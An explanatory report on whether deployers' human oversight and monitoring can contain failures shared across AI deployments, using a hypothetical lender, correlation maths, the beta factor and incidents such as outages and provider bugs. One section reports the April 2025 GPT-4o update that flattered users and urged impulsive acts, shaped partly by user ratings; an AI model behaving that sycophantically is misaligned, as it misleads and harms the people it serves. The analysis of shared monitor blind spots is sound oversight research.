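# Can human oversight and monitoring contain failures that spread across AI deployments?

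## What are project-level controls, and what makes a failure systemic?

An organisation uses human oversight and monitoring to keep watch on the artificial intelligence (AI) systems it uses. People review what a system produces, and software tracks whether its behaviour changes. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, and a deployment is one system used by one deployer for one purpose. A bank that scores loan applicants with one system and answers customers' questions with another has two deployments, each with its own tests, logs and responsible staff.

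Project-level controls are the safeguards that a deployer applies to its own deployment. They cover only that deployment, so they suit faults that stay within it. But many deployments depend on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which companies build many applications. The model provider, the company that builds and supplies the model, may serve many deployers, who may also buy data from the same suppliers and trade in the same markets. One fault can therefore affect many deployments at once, and systems that each work properly can still cause harm in combination. A systemic failure is one that harms many deployments, or the people and markets they serve. It is unclear whether controls designed for one deployment can contain such a failure.

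### One loan application, four controls

A hypothetical lender offers personal loans online. When somebody applies, the lender buys that person's record of debts and repayments from a credit bureau, its data supplier. The applicant also uploads three months of bank statements. A foundation model, rented from a model provider, turns the statements into a few figures: monthly income, how steady that income is, rent, and regular bills. A smaller scoring model, which the lender trained on its own past loans, combines these figures with the bureau's record to estimate the chance that the applicant will default. The software approves the loan if that chance is below 4%, refuses it if the chance is above 15%, and sends everything in between to a loan officer.

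Data quality checks examine the bureau's records and the figures from the statements as they arrive, looking for missing fields, impossible values and groups of applicants with too few records. A failed check can block a single record or send a whole batch back to the supplier.

A bias audit compares approvals or errors between groups, using a batch of past decisions and the applicants' sex, age or ethnicity where the lender knows it. If the gap is large, the lender may retrain the model, change a threshold or withdraw the system.

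Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to the right answer. Drift monitoring runs alongside the scoring model and looks for drift in the model's recent inputs and scores, and later in the repayments. If it finds a difference beyond a set limit, it alerts the staff, who can investigate, retrain the model or switch it off.

Human review is the last step before the applicant gets an answer. The loan officer reads one file along with the model's estimate, and can approve the loan, refuse it, ask for another document or overrule the software.

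Data checks and human review can stop a wrong decision before the applicant hears of it. Audits and drift monitors work on batches, so by the time either detects a problem, many applicants have already received their decisions. All four are limited to evidence from this lender's own files.

### Four kinds of failure

Suppose an engineer at the lender mislabels a field, and the scoring model treats yearly income as monthly income. The lender approves loans that people cannot repay, and may lose a lot of money. The failure is still local, because it stays inside one deployment and the lender has all the evidence it needs to find the cause.

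Now suppose the model provider releases an update that counts weekly wages as irregular income. Every lender that uses the model starts refusing weekly-paid workers at about the same time. These are correlated failures, which coincide more often than they would if each system failed independently. The update is their common cause, a single fault that makes several systems fail together. The applicant loses the usual remedy of trying another lender. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of sound applicants, independent errors shut one person in 400 out of both, while identical errors shut out one in 20.

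In a cascading failure, the output of one faulty system becomes the input that makes the next one fail. For example, one lender's payment software records a paid instalment as missed and sends the entry to the credit bureau. A second lender's scoring model, which is working correctly, then refuses the borrower a mortgage because of the false entry. The second lender would not find the fault by inspecting its own model, because the fault is in the first lender's software.

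The last kind is combined harm, in which every system works as intended. Suppose a factory closes, and each lender's model correctly raises its estimate of default for people in that town. When all the lenders cut back at once, shops that would have survived the closure fail too, and more borrowers default. Every estimate was sound when the model produced it, so there is no faulty system for a project-level control to find, and every deployment might pass its audit.

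Real cases can mix these kinds. A provider's faulty update can cause correlated errors at twenty lenders, and each lender can then feed false entries into the bureau.

Economists distinguished local from systemic problems long before AI, mostly by studying banks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) starts from Kaufman and Scott's widely cited definition of systemic risk, which refers to "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". It uses this and other definitions to identify four features of systemic risk: the scale of the damage, collective harm that can exceed the sum of individual losses, possible irreversibility, and connections complex enough for a failure to spread unpredictably. The weekly-paid workers show why the second feature matters. Each lender's loss of a few good customers is minor, but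 the workers lose access to credit altogether.

Hacker and colleagues criticise the narrower use of "systemic risk" in the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. The Act applies the term to the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). Hacker and colleagues object that older or smaller models can also do widespread damage. Their objection fits the lending cases, because training a credit-scoring model takes far less computation than the threshold, yet a flaw shared by many lenders' models could still shut a whole class of borrowers out of a market.

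### Same supplier or same mistake

Correlated failures can arise with or without a shared supplier. That difference is central to *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a study that Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland published on 23 November 2026. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) reports that the researchers distinguish two ways losses can spread.

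Concentration risk is the risk created when many deployers depend on the same supplier. The faulty update is one example, and an outage at a cloud company that hosts several lenders' systems would be another. The researchers cite the global IT outage of 2024, when a faulty update to cybersecurity software disabled about 8.5 million devices. AI did not cause the outage, but the dependence was of the same type.

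Correlation risk is the risk that systems from different suppliers make the same mistakes. For example, two lenders might rent models from rival providers that trained on similar data, and both models might misjudge weekly wages. Both systems would keep running, so neither lender would have an obvious reason to look for a problem.

A deployer can reduce concentration by adding a second supplier, but this may help less than it seems to, because separate applications may depend on the same underlying model or cloud infrastructure (Business Quarter, *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience*, 2026). A second supplier may do nothing about correlation, which is also harder to notice than concentration. Zurich expects the pattern to emerge through claims, complaints, regulatory action or litigation across otherwise unconnected organisations, and most of these come after somebody has suffered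 a loss.

The researchers also sorted AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely their losses could spread. The engineer's mislabelled field would fall into the first zone, which holds limited, understandable losses that existing insurance can in principle cover. The provider's update belongs in the second because it has an identifiable cause and many victims. The third zone holds errors that are hard to understand and for which liability is unclear. The fourth holds systemic risks whose scale and causes hardly anyone can determine in advance. A risk can move between zones as more companies adopt AI or as controls improve.

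This vocabulary is useful, but the evidence behind it is thin. It rests on 50 expert interviews from July to September 2026, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Insurers have good reason to think hard about losses that happen together, since their business depends on most losses happening separately, but they also have a commercial interest in the subject. More importantly, the researchers did not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost, so the study supports a claim about where companies are exposed but not about how large the exposure is.

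In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research literature, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also find that a small number of models, mostly from the US and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. They describe this reliance as creating single points of failure, because faults in one model can pass to all the applications that depend on it. They are less certain about correlated failures in separately developed models, which "may share vulnerabilities" because they seem to process information in similar ways.

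Bengio and colleagues also note that because one model serves so many sectors, developers and regulators struggle to understand and monitor all its applications. A provider that discovers a fault may therefore not know where it will do damage. Zurich advises companies to map their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers, and to test whether they can override the AI's decisions or switch to an alternative. This is sensible advice for a lender, but following it would not reveal what was going wrong at the lender's competitors.

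### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act puts its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as one example. The Act addresses all four controls for such systems, though unevenly.

Of the project-level controls, human review has the strongest legal basis. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, though the article doesn't require a person to look at every file. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates, based on the provider's instructions for use. That would include monitoring for drift where the instructions call for it, but the article has no separate rule on drift. Financial institutions already subject to EU rules on internal governance meet the monitoring duty by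 complying with those rules, so the AI Act would add little to what many lenders must already do to monitor their systems.

The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties on data. According to *Article 10 data and data governance*, an online guide to the Act, the data it uses for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A deployer is responsible for the relevance and representativeness of input data only to the extent that it controls that data. The invented lender would probably have both sets of duties, because a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name counts as a provider under the Act.

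Bias audits have the weakest basis in the EU AI Act. Providers must take measures against bias in their data sets. Deployers that use a system to evaluate credit ratings must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explained in a 2024 summary of the Act. Neither duty requires recurring audits of a lender's actual decisions.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules in its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to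 high-risk AI embedded in regulated products.

Most of these duties concern one system at one company. A partial exception is that a deployer with reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor, as well as the authorities. The law on incident reports and critical suppliers applies from that point.

### Three questions for every control

A control can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so each one needs separate tests of whether it stops the error, whether it reveals the fault, and whether anyone can see that other deployments have the same fault.

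The provider's faulty update shows how the answers can differ. A loan officer opens the file of a nurse who is paid weekly, sees that she has held the same job for six years, and overrules the low score. That stops one error, but if the officer treats the case as a one-off, the fault stays in the model and the next nurse has to rely on another officer catching it. Drift monitoring might register a fall in the share of applicants with steady income some days after the update, and staff might then trace the fall to the new version. They would have found the fault, but only after the software had refused several hundred people.

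The third question would matter much less if the answer to the first were always yes. If every lender caught every wrong refusal, the errors would never add up to a systemic harm, and nobody would need to know that they had a common source. (Combined harm is different, since it involves no errors to catch.) When errors do get through, thirty other lenders may see the same fall in steady incomes in the week of the update. One may attribute it to the season and another to a new advertising campaign that has brought in different customers. Neither can tell from its own files that the other lenders are seeing the same fall.

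## How much protection is lost when safeguards or systems share a weakness?

Sharing a model doesn't necessarily make any one deployment less reliable. A lender that rents a popular foundation model may even have fewer serious faults than it would with its own. But lenders that share a model are more likely to fail at the same time, and it is easy to underestimate how much more likely.

### A hundred deployers and one model

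Suppose 100 deployers each have a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year, so the group averages one fault a year. If the faults are independent, 37% of years have no faults, and most of the others have one, two or three. The chance that ten or more deployers have a fault in the same year is about one in 13 million.

Now suppose that all 100 deployers use the same model, and that a fault in that model is the only thing that can go wrong. The average is still one fault a year, but 99 years in 100 have no faults, and in the other year all 100 deployers fail together. A year with ten or more faults is about 130,000 times as likely as it was when the deployers failed independently.

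A deployer cannot tell from its own incident log or audits which of these situations it is in, because in both it has a 90% chance of going ten years without a fault.

Even the pooled records could mislead. The chance that all 100 deployers go ten years without a fault is about one in 23,000 if they fail independently, but 90% if they share the model. A regulator who saw such a record might conclude that the systems were exceptionally safe, when they may simply not have had their first shared fault yet.

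### Three checks with one blind spot

Safeguards within a single deployment can share a weakness too. Suppose a lender runs three checks on its decisions, and each check misses 20% of faults. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of faults, or eight out of every 1,000.

But suppose 10% of faults are invisible to all three checks, perhaps because the people who designed them had the same wrong idea about weekly wages. Each check independently misses one in nine of the remaining faults. Its overall miss rate is still 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/9 = 20%, so testing any single check would give the same score as before. But all three checks now miss 0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1% of faults, which lets 101 in 1,000 through.

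A fourth check with the same blind spot would only reduce the 101 to 100. A much worse check that worked differently could help far more. If it missed half of all faults, independently of the other three checks, it would cut the 101 to about 51.

Dung and Mai (2025) make a similar point about techniques meant to keep advanced AI safe in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, they would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails more frequently but in different circumstances from the others.

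A deployer can partly measure this overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains that the chance of two safeguards both failing is the product of their separate failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how much the same cases tend to be difficult for both. For any two of the lender's checks, the product is 4% and the covariance adds 7.1 percentage points, so both miss 11.1% of faults. The covariance tends to be positive even when different people build the safeguards, because some cases are hard for everyone.

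Ghanem proposes using known faults to estimate the overlap. When one AI system checks another's work, the test compares how often the checker misses the other system's own errors with how often it misses independently planted errors. The test is practical, but staff can only plant faults they have thought of, and a shared blind spot may consist of faults nobody thought of. Testing safeguards in pairs can also understate the problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 67 language models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, about twice as many as expected from their pairwise correlations.

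### Why a shared error does not average out

People often combine many estimates in the hope that the errors will cancel, and a short derivation gives the limit on how much they can. Suppose N systems each make an error with variance σ², a measure of how widely the error spreads around its mean. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two systems, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The covariance of each pair is ρσ².

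The variance of a sum is the sum of every variance and every covariance. With N systems there are N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, since each system pairs with every other and each pair counts twice. Taking the average divides the sum by N, which divides its variance by N²:

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N²

Var(average) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The (1 − ρ)σ²/N term shrinks as N grows because errors specific to one system cancel against errors specific to others. The ρσ² term does not depend on N. The number of covariances grows almost as fast as N², so dividing their sum by N² does not make it disappear. If each error consists of a shared part and a private part, averaging the N errors leaves the shared part unchanged.

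Even a small correlation between systems can greatly reduce the benefit of adding more of them. With 100 systems and a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the variance of the average is 0.109σ², about what nine independent systems would achieve. A million such systems could not do better than ten independent ones. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a measured example in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes.

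The formula also applies to the 100 deployers. The share of them with a fault averages 1% a year in both cases, but its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about one percentage point when they are independent and ten when they share the model. Variance does not measure an error that is always the same, however. If every system underestimates weekly-paid workers' income by 10% every time, that error adds nothing to the variance, and averaging cannot remove it.

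### The beta factor

Engineers have faced the same problem with pumps, valves and sensors. They usually give safety systems spare components, but Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat explain in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* that a single event affecting several components can undo the benefit. For example, a second pump adds little protection if a flood in the basement can disable both.

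The beta-factor model, which the engineer Fleming proposed, splits each component's failure rate λ into independent failures and common-cause failures, which disable the whole group:

λ = λ(independent) + λ(common cause)

β = λ(common cause) / λ

β is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the β-factor model is still the default for these failures in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems.

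Ten pumps that each fail to start 1% of the time would all fail together once in 10^20 attempts if their failures were independent. If just 1% of each pump's failures came from a cause that disables all ten (a β of 1%), they would all fail together once in 10,000 attempts. The lender's three checks had a β of 50%, because half of each check's misses came from the common blind spot. Even a β of 5% would have let through about 17 faults in 1,000, about twice as many as independent checks.

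Since common-cause failures are rare, engineers often estimate β with a structured checklist rather than from failure records alone. The beta-factor model is also crude because it assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group. According to an Idaho National Laboratory (INL) report for the US nuclear regulator, the regulator's plant risk models use a more detailed alternative, the alpha-factor model. This model can distinguish events that disable two components from events that disable three or more.

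Researchers have begun to apply the beta factor to AI. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* uses it to grade audits and argues that AI is a worse case than the older examples. Two systems built on one foundation model share a component by design, whereas separate engineering teams may make the same mistake by coincidence.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the model to three AI agents that vote on an answer. A shared failure defeats all three at once, and the rule that combines their votes is another single point of failure, which adding agents cannot fix. One possible remedy, which the paper does not evaluate, is to send a case to a human reviewer whenever the agents disagree. This would not catch a fault that leads all three to the same wrong answer, because the agents would not disagree.

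### Programs that should have failed separately

Researchers can measure shared failures unusually directly in software, by running many programs on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. The system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

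In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs and found that the versions failed on the same inputs too often for their failures to be independent.

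*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that the average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, while the average group of three, taking a majority vote, failed on about 40. Voting cut failures by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, the groups would have failed on only about 1.5 inputs per million, so the actual group failure rate was about 27 times as high.

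Critics blamed the students' working methods and argued that a more disciplined process would remove most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA-led group had reached the same conclusion about independence using 20 programs written through a closely related process. They also found that programs could fail on the same input because of seemingly unrelated mistakes in different parts of the code. In another study, Leveson and a colleague found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures, perhaps because the people who write tests overlook the same things as the people who write programs.

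*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had made the same error, calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

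Voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group failed on 419. So voting removed the isolated errors of a few bad programs, but it could not correct a mistake that two members of a group shared.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, they simulated majority votes among the rest. A program or a vote counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every remaining test.

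Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. Nogueira and colleagues compared these gains with those they calculated for programs that fail independently. A vote of five achieved 44% of the calculated gain, which implies that independent programs would have reached a reliability of about 0.95. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24%.

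| Members of a five-program vote | Share of the possible gain when they are the same | Share when they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

A deployer that wants a second opinion should therefore start by using a different model, because rewording the question to the same model achieves very little. But the best pair of models scored 0.97, and the strongest model alone scored 0.98, so a deployer could have done slightly better by finding the strongest model and using it alone.

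Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. An organisation that compared only the symptoms might have recorded 16 separate problems. Similarly, one faulty model could produce different complaints at a lender, a hospital and an employer, making the shared fault harder to see.

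The study didn't use the strongest models available, and contest problems are much tidier than most real work. Nogueira and colleagues argue that tidy problems are a best case for independent errors, because vague specifications and tangled dependencies would create more shared mistakes. That is plausible, though larger systems can also fail independently in more ways. The 44% result is for these programs and can't be transferred directly to audits or human reviewers.

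### Can redundancy or detection reduce the shared risk?

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that neither redundancy nor detection can remove the system-wide part of the risk from AI agents, and that only preventive measures can reduce it. This claim is much stronger than the experiments above support.

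In Nagaraj and Lee's basic model, many agents run on one foundation model. Each agent suffers its own random harm, which averages 0.15, and a shared shock has a 3% chance of adding a harm of 1 to every agent. The expected harm per agent is therefore 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. Nagaraj and Lee then calculate the average harm in the worst 5% of outcomes, which financial economists call expected shortfall. With a very large number of agents, the individual harms average out to 0.15. The shock still occurs in three-fifths of the worst outcomes, so expected shortfall levels off at 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75, no matter how many agents are added. Without the shock, it would fall to 0.15.

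This is correct, and it is the ρσ² term in another setting. But the extra agents all use the same model. If the agents were split evenly between two models with independent shocks, expected shortfall would fall to about 0.66, and with ten such models it would fall to about 0.32. Diversity therefore reduces the shared risk to the extent that different models fail independently, which is why Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any one model. They also prove that agents on entirely different models can still create a common risk if they copy each other more under stress.

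Structure can also help with cascading failures. In another part of the model, a compromised agent can compromise others. If each one compromises fewer than one other agent on average, the outbreak stays small. If the average is two, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents. Dividing the agents into 16 isolated groups caps an outbreak that starts in one place at 5% of all agents.

The argument about detection is weaker because its conclusion follows almost directly from an assumption. Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection cannot reduce irreversible harm, such as a payment that nobody can recall, but they assume that detection happens only after the harmful action. They count a mandatory human sign-off before the action as prevention, so their result does not cover a loan officer who must approve each payment.

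In their own model, detection is useful against harm that builds up gradually. In one example, a trading agent starts drifting towards its borrowing limit, which it will reach in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second detects the drift after about 3.5 seconds on average, leaving plenty of time to intervene. If the monitor checks only every 30 seconds, their formula gives an average delay of more than 17 minutes, which is far too late to help.

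The same reasoning applies to the 0.75, which was calculated with the harm from a shared shock held fixed. Early detection may shorten the shock. If it halved the harm, expected shortfall would drop to 0.45, even though the shock remained just as likely. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that all these numbers are illustrative. They describe the probability of a shared shock as one of the hardest quantities to estimate, because an organisation may have seen one such event in its history or none. The model helps show which measures could work and under what conditions, but a regulator cannot use it to determine how large the risk is.

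The harm from the faulty update to the lenders' model grows with the time taken to correct it. Suppose the update makes each of 30 lenders wrongly refuse 20 applicants a day. The lenders will have wrongly refused 18,000 people if they correct the fault after 30 days, but 1,800 if they correct it after three. Suppose also that each lender has a 5% chance per week of discovering the fault. A single lender would take 20 weeks on average to find it, but if all 30 search independently, there is a nearly 80% chance that at least one finds it in the first week. The other lenders will go on wrongly refusing people unless the one that finds the fault realises that it lies in the provider's model and warns somebody.

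## Why do AI systems from different companies make the same mistakes?

Two lenders can refuse the same nurse a loan for the same wrong reason because a provider released a faulty update. This can also happen if one lender uses an adapted copy of the model that the other rents, or if their providers depend on the same cloud service. Even models that two companies built separately may make mistakes on the same cases.

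### One model under several names

The simplest explanation is that the systems share components. In a 2022 paper, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford conjectured that systems built on the same training data or the same foundation model would tend to fail the same people. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) links this to algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The 2022 paper introduced a measure of how far separate systems exclude the same individuals, and its results supported the conjecture, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026).

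Shared parts are easy to miss when a company adapts an existing model and releases it under a new name. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. When two Meta models, a version of Llama 3.2 that handles images and the text-only Llama 3.1, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. This is unsurprising, since the image model builds on a related text-only model.

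Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of all the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A deployer that used one to check the other's answers would have missed almost all of these errors, and may have had no warning that it would.

### The GPT-4o update

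In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the fault lasted about five days.

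Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. The small number of users who had tried the new version also seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the model based on those results and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had started to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its training signals, and it now believes this helped make the model more agreeable. The trial also relied partly on users' ratings and preferences, so a model that had become better at pleasing people would tend to do well in it. This made the trial least effective at catching the fault that training had introduced.

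OpenAI does not mention deployers' own controls in its account of how the fault was discovered. A company whose staff used ChatGPT would have had trouble connecting a change in tone with an update, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Software that counted errors or failed requests would probably have missed the fault, since the answers were fluent and arrived on time. Because OpenAI controlled the model centrally, the fault reached everyone within two days, but OpenAI could also withdraw it from everyone in about one day.

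### Three bugs at Anthropic

A provider can also make a model's answers worse without changing the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025 in the systems that run Claude models.

From 5 August, one bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bug affected some users much more than others.

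A second bug, which began on 25 August, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic reversed the change that caused it on 2 September. A third bug sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. Anthropic withdrew the change behind that bug from one model on 4 September and from another on 12 September.

Users noticed the decline first and began to complain in early August. Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late in the month. Its own evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, lists the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

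Deployers who compared their experiences could still have been misled, because the share of misrouted requests varied by platform. Anthropic sells Claude directly and also through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. At the worst hourly rate, a direct customer sending 1,000 requests a day would have had 160 of them misrouted. A customer sending the same number through Amazon's platform, where the rate peaked at 0.18%, would have had about two a day. On Google's platform, the rate stayed below 0.0004%, or less than one request in 250 days. Only Anthropic was in a position to see the whole pattern, and it writes that the mixture of reports looked like random, inconsistent degradation.

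The incident also shows the difference between depending on a model and depending on the platform that serves it. All three deployers relied on the same model, but the ones that bought it through a cloud platform escaped nearly all of the damage. Using a different platform would not have protected them if the fault had been in the model itself.

### An outage at three providers

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*).

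Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports the companies' explanations. OpenAI said a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool from about 7:43 to 8:17 Pacific Time, and its status page later recorded a second period of errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue whose effects ended by 9:16. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

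Those partners matter because rival providers now share buildings. SpaceX rents a data centre called Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A deployer that used Claude and kept Grok as its backup might therefore have had both on one company's premises without knowing it. But nobody has publicly confirmed that the three outages had a common cause, and OpenAI's routing error sounds like a separate problem. That morning's outages show that a backup can fail at the same time as the main service, but they are weak evidence about why.

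An outage is at least easy to recognise. A deployer's software gets an error message or no answer, and it can switch to another provider if one is still working. Public status pages show that other customers have the same problem. Anthropic's bugs lasted far longer because the service kept returning answers.

### Commercial systems that fail together

An early study, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), measured how often models that different companies built separately give the same wrong answers. It used records from 2020 to 2022 of commercial systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++. For each of three tasks, three competing systems had judged the same examples, drawn from eleven datasets in all.

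In every dataset, all three systems failed on the same examples more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The share of examples that all three got wrong was often about half the best system's error rate, so both alternatives would also have failed roughly half of the people the best system failed.

| Task and dataset | Best system wrong | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in fact |
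|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Improving individual systems did little to correct the mistakes that every system made. Amazon's sentiment system corrected 303 of its earlier mistakes on the WAIMAI dataset between 2020 and 2021, but none of them were on examples that both rivals had also got wrong. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, only 10% of the corrections were on examples that every other system had got wrong, although such examples made up 27% of the mistakes available to correct. A provider could therefore truthfully report higher accuracy while hardly helping the people whom every system had failed.

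Toups and colleagues did not adjust for examples that are hard for every system, arguing that difficulty depends on who is judging. For example, they easily labelled a sample of the faces that all three systems had misread. Measuring failures without this adjustment is reasonable, since a person whom every system misreads is badly served whatever the reason, but it leaves open whether the systems share a flaw or merely face the same hard cases.

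Human experts also fail together. Toups and colleagues compared three AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. After adjusting for how often each was wrong, they found that the doctors tended to be right or wrong on the same images even more than the models did. Compared with what independent models would produce, the three models were all right or all wrong together more often on darker skin and slightly less often on lighter skin. The dermatologists showed no such disparity. Two doctors are too few to represent a profession, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that human judgments are independent.

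### Agreement among 349 language models

Kim and colleagues ran a much larger test on language models. Their main data came from two public leaderboards where many models had answered the same multiple-choice questions. To avoid counting agreement on correct answers, they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, and the figures were 60% and 33%. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

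Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much different factors affect agreement. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added about 8. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. The HELM regression predicts that two models from different companies give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong if both have average accuracy, but 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

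Deployers that each choose the best model they can find may end up with more similar mistakes, even if they use different suppliers. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, so the total number of shared mistakes may still fall. But when one of them is wrong, there is less chance that a competitor's equally good model will get the case right.

### Twenty employers, one shortlist

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market to see how this agreement might affect applicants. Twenty language models rated 60 real résumés against real job descriptions. Each simulated firm used a model to rank the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. The study measured how many applicants would face systemic rejection, which occurs when every organisation a person applies to rejects them.

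If 20 firms each picked a quarter of the applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. If all 20 used the same model, they would all reject the same 75%. When the firms used different models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, which is far fewer than with a single model but more than 60 times as many as with random selection.

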